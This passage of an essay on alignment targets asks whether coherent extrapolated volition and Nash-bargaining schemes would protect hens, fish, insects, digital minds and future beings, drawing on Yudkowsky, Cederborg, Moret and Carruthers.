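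There is some direct evidence that information changes behaviour. *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California* (Lusk, 2010) examined egg sales in San Francisco and Oakland before the 2008 vote to outlaw cages. Demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose over the months before the vote, and also in response to newspaper articles about the proposal. Most shoppers had known little about how farmers kept hens, so the campaign seems to have taught them something they cared about.

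The Swiss campaign gives reason not to generalise from this. Its organisers believe the country had never discussed farm animals' lives so widely, yet support fell from about half in early polls to 37 percent. Voters also heard about food prices and how strict Swiss law already was. Advertising by the better-funded side probably accounts for some of the fall. An ideal process of reflection would presumably remove the influence of that advertising, but it would not remove the higher prices.

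Both cases cover only a few months of ordinary news and argument. They show which way some people's views move when they learn a little more, whereas CEV depends on where everyone's views would end up if they learned and thought vastly more. Changes over decades are harder to interpret, though they might seem a better guide.

### What past moral change can show

Americans have become more active on behalf of animals. Their spending on animal protection grew from $2.8 billion in 2006 to $7.4 billion in 2022, according to Giving Compass. Woolley, Carl Meyer and Zach Freitas-Groff studied grocery purchases by 40,000 to 60,000 American households, starting in 2004. By the end of 2019, the share that bought no meat in a given month had risen from about 5.0 to 6.2 percent, and the share that bought no animal products from 0.5 to 1.3 percent. Part of this increase seems to reflect people buying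 less food to eat at home, and the increase partly reversed in 2020. Over the same period, total meat consumption stayed level or rose.

The longer record is also mixed. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and given women and minorities equal rights, which suggests that people's concern for others can widen greatly. But factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, now kills over 70 billion land animals a year. One reason for the difference, according to Forethought, is that oppressed people won much of their progress by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do. People who don't yet exist and digital minds built not to complain can't do it either.

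This doesn't settle what idealised people would want. Extrapolation is supposed to do some of what protest did, by making people fully aware of what others go through. A superintelligent AI might show A what life in a cage is like for a hen far better than any campaigner could. But protest also put pressure on those who kept ignoring people, and no amount of information about hens would do that. Nobody knows how much of the past widening of people's care came from understanding and how much from pressure.

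Even the widening has other possible explanations. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread by historical accident, because they suited industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. People also tend to judge the past by the values they now hold, so they would see almost any path to those values as progress.

### Whether people would agree after reflection

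Forethought is also sceptical that reflection would bring people together. On this view, people agree about morality as much as they do partly because they have thought so little about it. Two people who start from the same spot are still close after each walks ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. With superintelligent advisers, people could take their moral thinking much further, starting from different intuitions and making different choices about which arguments to trust. Two people might both come to care only about happiness and still disagree about which experiences are best.

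The essay is about whether most people would agree on what makes a future nearly as good as possible and be motivated to bring it about. Protecting the hen requires much less than that. The essay compares two moral views, each with a ranked list of improvements, and finds that they can agree on items near the top even if they disagree further down. This is encouraging for the hen, because an end to painful confinement could easily be near the top of many people's lists after reflection. People are much more likely to disagree about what counts as a good life for a digital mind.

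People might also reject the results of their own reflection. In Forethought's example, someone is buying her partner a birthday present. After countless years of ethical thought, she might no longer be able to justify putting her partner's interests first, but that doesn't mean she would give the money to strangers now. She might also consult only advisers who shared her starting assumptions, as politicians do. This objection applies most strongly to an ordinary bargain, in which people negotiate with their current preferences. CEV could help the hen even if the arguments for doing so didn't persuade the present A.

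### Whether wealth would do what reflection might not

A person could give far more to the hen without caring about her any more than she does now, if an AI made her rich enough. Most people's selfish wants become less urgent as they satisfy them, while there may always be another animal to help. Suppose A's utility is

$$u_A=\ln x_A+0.001\,x_C,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_C$ are now amounts of wealth and not shares of one unit. An extra unit is worth $1/x_A$ to A if she keeps it and 0.001 if she gives it to C, so she keeps everything until she has 1,000 units and gives away everything beyond that. With 1,000 units in total, she gives nothing. With a million, she gives 99.9 percent. The tiny amounts people now spend on hens would then say very little about what they would do after an economic boom.

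Forethought takes this argument seriously because it expects the people who make decisions after such a boom to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. But it notes that the very rich don't yet behave this way. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that. Some selfish wants may also never be fully satisfied, such as a wish to live another thousand years or to own more galaxies than a rival.

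People with great wealth would spend most of it on the wants that are hardest to satisfy, and those wants may not be kind. If A's last term measured the extent of untouched wilderness instead of the welfare of the animals in it, she would spend 99.9 percent of a million units on wilderness, regardless of how the animals fared.

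## Interests that no bargainer shares or that some want harmed

Wealth can turn a little concern into a lot of help, but it does nothing where there is no concern at all. Suppose the AI could cool its computers with seawater in a way that slowly kills a billion fish. This would make one bargainer's gain from the deal a millionth larger and leave everyone else's gain unchanged. If no bargainer cares about fish, the product of the gains also rises by a millionth, so the Nash solution includes the seawater. With $n$ bargainers, whose gains are $g_1$ to $g_n$, the comparison is

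$$(1+\varepsilon)\,g_1g_2\cdots g_n>g_1g_2\cdots g_n,$$

which holds for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The harm to the fish appears on neither side, so a trillion dead fish would make no difference. Nor would a different bargaining solution. The seawater makes one bargainer better off and none worse off, so every efficient solution uses it.

Adding bargainers helps only if they care at least a little. In the additive model, if eight billion equal bargainers each valued a unit for the fish at a billionth of a unit for themselves, they would together give the fish a weight of 8. They would reject the seawater unless its benefit was more than eight times the harm. If they each gave the fish no weight, they would never reject it.

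Indifferent people don't always choose cruelty. In the comments on the LessWrong post *CEV: a utilitarian critique* (2013), JGWeissman pointed out that people who eat hamburgers want the hamburgers and not the suffering, and that an AI could supply one without the other. Selfish bargainers would agree to this if the substitute were slightly cheaper. If it were slightly more expensive, they would keep farming cattle, and if it cost the same, the Nash product would give them no reason to prefer either.

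### Why nobody at the table cares

Bargainers may fail to care about a being because nobody knows that it exists or can suffer. Moret worries about digital minds that an AI might create inside itself, as subprograms that do research or oversee other programs. Pain seems to have evolved to steer animals' behaviour, and an AI improving its own internal processes might produce something similar. A and B could ask for a better weather forecast and never learn that producing it hurt digital minds, even if A cared a great deal about such minds.

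CEV can deal with this better than an ordinary bargain can, since it is based on what people would want if they knew what the AI knows. But the AI would first have to recognise the suffering. In an ordinary bargain, someone who knew about the suffering might also keep quiet. If B profits from the forecasts and A would object to them if she knew about the suffering, B does better by not telling her.

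With wild fish, the problem is more likely to be indifference. Suppose A and B know that the seawater will kill the fish painfully, have thought about it, and still wouldn't give up a cent to prevent it. More information won't help, because the only thing they might be wrong about is what matters. To protect the fish, the bargain would have to give their interests weight even though neither A nor B cares about them.

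In the 2013 discussion, JGWeissman doubted that insects can feel, but thought that if they can, people running simulations of nature could replace each insect's mind with a simple model of its behaviour. A commenter called Utilitarian replied that this might make the simulations more expensive or less accurate. JGWeissman was not willing to give up a very good future because a tiny fraction of its computing power might go to simulations in which animals suffer. That judgement weighs suffering against a large benefit, whereas people who did not care about insects at all would let them suffer just to avoid an inaccuracy too small to notice.

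A few people do care about insects, though. Utilitarian estimated that there are $10^{18}$ insects and considered their possible suffering enormously important. If one person in 10,000 feels the same way, a bargain among everyone alive would include about 800,000 such people. A bargain among five people chosen at random would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any, and a bargain among a hundred would have about a 1 percent chance. Letting more people into the bargain would therefore make it more likely to include someone who cares about insects. It would do little for the subprograms, which nobody knows about, or for fish that nobody cares about.

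### The selfish majority and the contributors' check

People may also know about the victims and want to exploit them, like the 90 percent in Yudkowsky's "selfish bastards" problem who want to own artificial people and be free to hurt them. Suppose there are ten bargainers, and slavery would raise the gains of nine of them by 10 percent each. Together, these increases multiply the product of the gains by about 2.36, so the tenth person can stop slavery only if it would reduce her own gain by more than 58 percent, and nothing stops it if she doesn't care about the victims.

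On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that the usual reasons for sharing control with the majority fail here. Being fair to the 90 percent would be unfair to the artificial people. The AI project's contributors wouldn't be betraying their supporters, because in this scenario the 90 percent neither supported the project nor gave it permission. And the contributors have no reason to think reflection has brought the majority closer to what is right. But contributors who could inspect and rewrite the result would be tempted to take the future for themselves, so Yudkowsky limits them to approving or rejecting it.

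Under Yudkowsky's further rules for this check, the AI deletes any worry about the check when it extrapolates everyone's wishes, so that the prospect of a veto can't influence the result. The check gives more weight to those who contributed more. The contributors must decide whether the result is too horrible to allow, and may not reject it merely because they prefer the fallback.

If they do reject it, the fallback leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others' wishes or welfare if given unchecked power. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could consistently complain about this, because someone who believes it is fine to act without regard for others can't object when others exclude that part of him without asking.

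The check doesn't protect beings that the contributors ignore. If the contributors are horrified by slavery but indifferent to fish, they will approve a future in which artificial people are free but seawater cooling harms fish. Caring slightly about fish wouldn't change this, because they still wouldn't find the harm too horrible to allow. One contributor who cared intensely wouldn't change it either, unless her view prevailed when the AI combined the contributors' wishes.

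If the contributors rejected the first result for some other reason, the fallback might help the fish, depending on who counts as "others". If only people count, a contributor who is kind to people but careless about fish would be included unchanged. If every sentient being counts, the AI would discard the part of almost everyone that is willing to let fish suffer. That would protect the fish very well, but only because the designers had decided in advance that fish count.

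### How a parliament can reward hatred

The slave owners in Yudkowsky's example mostly want power, but some people may want others' suffering for its own sake. Thomas Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that Bostrom's parliament would give such people extra influence, because its delegates bargain as if failing to agree would mean picking a dictator by lottery.

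In Yudkowsky's example, 1 percent of people want a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99 percent would all build the same heaven, worth 1 to them, then without a deal they can expect

$$0.99\times 1+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01.$$

This is less than the 0 they would get from an empty future, so they would give up all the resources to avoid it.

The haters' share depends on how bad their hell is and how much they want it. Suppose it is $k$ times as bad for the others as heaven is good, and the haters want it $k$ times as much as they want all the resources. They get nothing out of anyone else's heaven. Without a deal, they can expect $0.01k$ and the others can expect $0.99-0.01k$. These add up to 0.99 of what there is to divide, so hardly anything is left to bargain over and the haters end up with about $k$ percent. They get a tenth if $k$ is 10, half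 if it is 50, and everything if it is 100. A group of the same size that only wanted resources for itself would get 1 percent. As Cederborg puts it in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), the more harm someone wants to inflict, the more power they gain over the AI.

Cederborg's original example is worse, because his haters won't give up the harm they want in exchange for resources. They are religious fanatics who think everyone else deserves punishment, and they give up the chance of the worst punishment in exchange for a lesser one. For each heretic, the AI creates $10^{15}$ new minds that this heretic will care about as much as possible, and then torments those minds. The main victims of the compromise are therefore new beings with no voice in it, created as targets because somebody would care about them. The fanatics sincerely want this punishment and aren't threatening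 it to gain an advantage.

When Yudkowsky acknowledged the flaw, he wrote that anyone who couldn't be relied on to notice it, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. The proposal had been on Arbital since 2016, and in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis* (2024) Cederborg stresses that the flaw went unnoticed for years and might never have been found.

One early reply to Cederborg's post was that the argument needs almost unlimited badness, but human preferences have limits. A limit does help. If nothing could be more than ten times as bad for a person as heaven is good, the 99 percent could expect 0.89 without a deal, so they would never give up more than 11 percent, though that is still eleven times the haters' share of the population. Cederborg doubts that the limit is so low, because a superintelligent AI could probably devise something far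 worse than anything a person can imagine.

A later commenter on the same post guessed that no one would still want eternal torture for others after proper reflection, and that true fanatics are rare anyway. If only one person in a million wanted a hell with $k=100$, the others would give up only about 0.01 percent to avoid it. Cederborg answers that the parliament would still give the largest bonus to whoever remained most determined to hurt others. He also thinks nobody is likely to build this version of CEV now that people know about the flaw.

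One repair would be to remove the lottery, but Cederborg points out that a united 51 percent could then do whatever it liked to the other 49 percent, even if it only mildly enjoyed hurting them. Another repair would allow only deals that leave everyone better off than they would be without the AI. He thinks no such deal exists, because among billions of people some would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished. One fanatic whom nothing could compensate would be enough, so this is hard to rule out.

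### Hostility towards someone with no seat

A Nash bargain measured from a world without the AI protects the bargainers from a hostile majority, because it maximizes the product of their gains over that world, and a deal that left any of them with no gain would reduce the product to zero. A hen's gains are not part of the product, so only the bargainers' care protects her from someone who wants to hurt her.

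In the additive model, hostility is a negative care weight. Suppose A's weight for the hen is 0.2, B's is −0.2, and the AI could hurt her without using any resources. For each unit of harm, A loses 0.2 and B gains 0.2. If B then gives A 0.2 out of his share, both are as well off as before. The product is 0.25 whether they spare the hen or hurt her, so B's hostility exactly cancels A's care.

| A's care weight | B's care weight | What the bargain does to the hen |
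|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.2 | leaves her alone |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | either, since the product is the same |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | harm equivalent to losing 2.5 units |
| 0 | −0.001 | as much harm as the AI can do |

When B's weight is −0.3, he can more than compensate A for harm to the hen. The product is highest when B gives A the entire unit and the hen suffers 2.5 units of harm. A's utility is then $1-0.2\times2.5=0.5$, the same as she would get from an even split with the hen unharmed, and B's is 0.75. A accepts the harm in exchange for a larger share, even though she cares about the hen.

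The multiplicative model can't represent active harm, but hostility reduces the hen's share in the same way. If A's weight is 0.2 and B's is −0.1, the hen gets 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the difference goes to B.

Few people hate hens, so faint but widespread care would usually be enough to protect them. In the additive model, a thousand equal bargainers with weights of 0.002 would outweigh one with a weight of −1. A digital mind that nobody cared about would have no such protection. Moret mentions people who might run simulations full of suffering for entertainment or out of sadism. One mildly hostile bargainer would be enough to get such simulations into the deal.

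The lottery could also distort how much influence the hen's advocates have. In one of his replies, Cederborg imagines two animal-rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd wants animals not to suffer. Jeff mainly wants people to have the right morality, and once he learns that many would go on eating meat even after reflection, he wants them punished. The parliament would give Jeff far more power than Todd, and Jeff might well use it to punish people rather than to help hens.

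Cederborg suggests counting a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for her wellbeing or she approves of the AI counting it. This would stop the fanatics from using the punishment of heretics to win concessions. But as he states it, the rule protects only the individuals from whom the AI takes its goals, and the hen isn't one of them. If the designers extended it to her, only preferences that express concern for her wellbeing would count, because she can't approve of any others. The AI would then ignore B's hostility while still counting A's care. The rule still wouldn't stop a farmer who cages her to save money, because he isn't expressing a preference about her.

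### Where representation should stop

Even a very small direct weight would protect a being that nobody cares about from being harmed for a negligible benefit to others. Suppose the fish had a trustee whose factor had an exponent of 0.01. Seawater cooling that increased one bargainer's gain by one part in a million would go ahead only if it reduced the fish's gain by less than about 0.01 percent. The bargain would always leave the fish better off than they would be without a deal, because otherwise their factor, and so the whole product, would be zero.

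The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects to giving animals representatives. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), he considers a contract like Rawls's in which some contractors speak for animals, much as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its dead owner's will. In his view, there would be no principled reason to deny representatives to plants, micro-organisms, mountains and ancient buildings, and rights would multiply until nobody could accept the result.

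Moret limits who should count to beings with a real chance of being sentient. We don't have to be sure that a being can suffer, because even some chance of harming it is a reason not to. Vertebrates and many invertebrates therefore count, as do digital minds if there is a real chance that they can feel. Mountains and buildings don't, since nothing suggests that they feel anything.

This answers most of Carruthers's worry about mountains, though somebody still has to decide how small a chance is negligible. It also leaves open how much each being should count. If each of $10^{18}$ insects had a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, and therefore counted for a millionth of a person, insects would together outweigh humanity by about 125 to 1.

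Carruthers also expects the animals' representatives to insist on equal rights with humans, because people who have no moral beliefs yet have no reason to settle for less. This demand is a problem for Rawls's contract but not for a Nash product, in which a trustee's exponent can be as low as 0.01. Carruthers's main objection is that the representatives are arbitrary. The contract is supposed to explain where morality comes from, and it can't do that if the contractors must already believe that animals matter before they will let anyone speak for them.

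People designing an AI can give fish a trustee simply because they think it is bad for fish to suffer, without explaining where morality comes from. But if nobody with power over the design thinks so, nobody has a reason to appoint the trustee. A general rule might avoid this problem. Someone who cares about dogs and chimpanzees might agree to represent every being with a real chance of sentience, partly because she knows she may be overlooking some. The rule would cover subprograms she has never heard of and fish she doesn't much like.

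Carruthers also considers protecting animals only through the people who care about them, as we protect beautiful old buildings. Hurting an animal in public would then wrong the people it distresses, but one could tell those upset by factory farms and laboratories, "If it upsets you, don't think about it". One difficulty he sees is that this approach doesn't clearly explain why it is wrong to torture a cat at home. Another is that it makes cruelty wrong because of how onlookers feel, not because of what happens to the animal. The approach would offer even less to a digital mind whose suffering nobody can see.

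### Beings that do not exist yet

A rule based on sentience also has to cover beings that the AI might create. Under Moret's Sentientist CEV, the AI adds the wishes of any new beings before deciding what to do next. If settlers spread wildlife to another planet, the animals would count as soon as they existed. Moret expects their wish not to suffer to be so strong that the AI would almost certainly end their suffering.

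Someone could flood the extrapolation base with new members. In the 2013 discussion, the commenter DanArmak imagined a person copying himself until his values dominated. In the multiplicative model, one carer with a weight of 0.5 among ten bargainers gets the hen 0.05. If one of the nine selfish bargainers first made 90 copies of himself, the hen would get 0.005. An AI that counted future beings in advance could similarly flood the base with the easily satisfied minds that Moret warns about.

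Under Moret's safeguard, existing beings decide, through their extrapolated wishes, which new ones the AI creates. They would know that every new mind will count once it exists, so they would have reason not to let the AI create billions of minds with trivial wishes and give them control of the future. Mestroyer had answered DanArmak similarly, suggesting that people's extrapolated wishes from before any race to make copies could rule out the race or give copies less weight. Neither answer would stop someone who made his copies before the AI started.

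The safeguard could also discourage people from creating minds that would have good lives. Suppose A and B are selfish and each have half a unit. A new mind with equal weight would leave each of them with a third of the total, so they would want to create it only if it raised the total above 1.5 units. They could keep their half shares by instead designing a mind that did the same work but that the AI didn't recognise as sentient.

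Counting beings only once they exist also leaves gaps in their protection. A subprogram that suffers for a thousandth of a second may be gone before the AI has taken its wishes into account. The person born in 2150 would have a full say from birth, but by then the AI would have spent decades acting on other people's wishes, and some of the results might be permanent.
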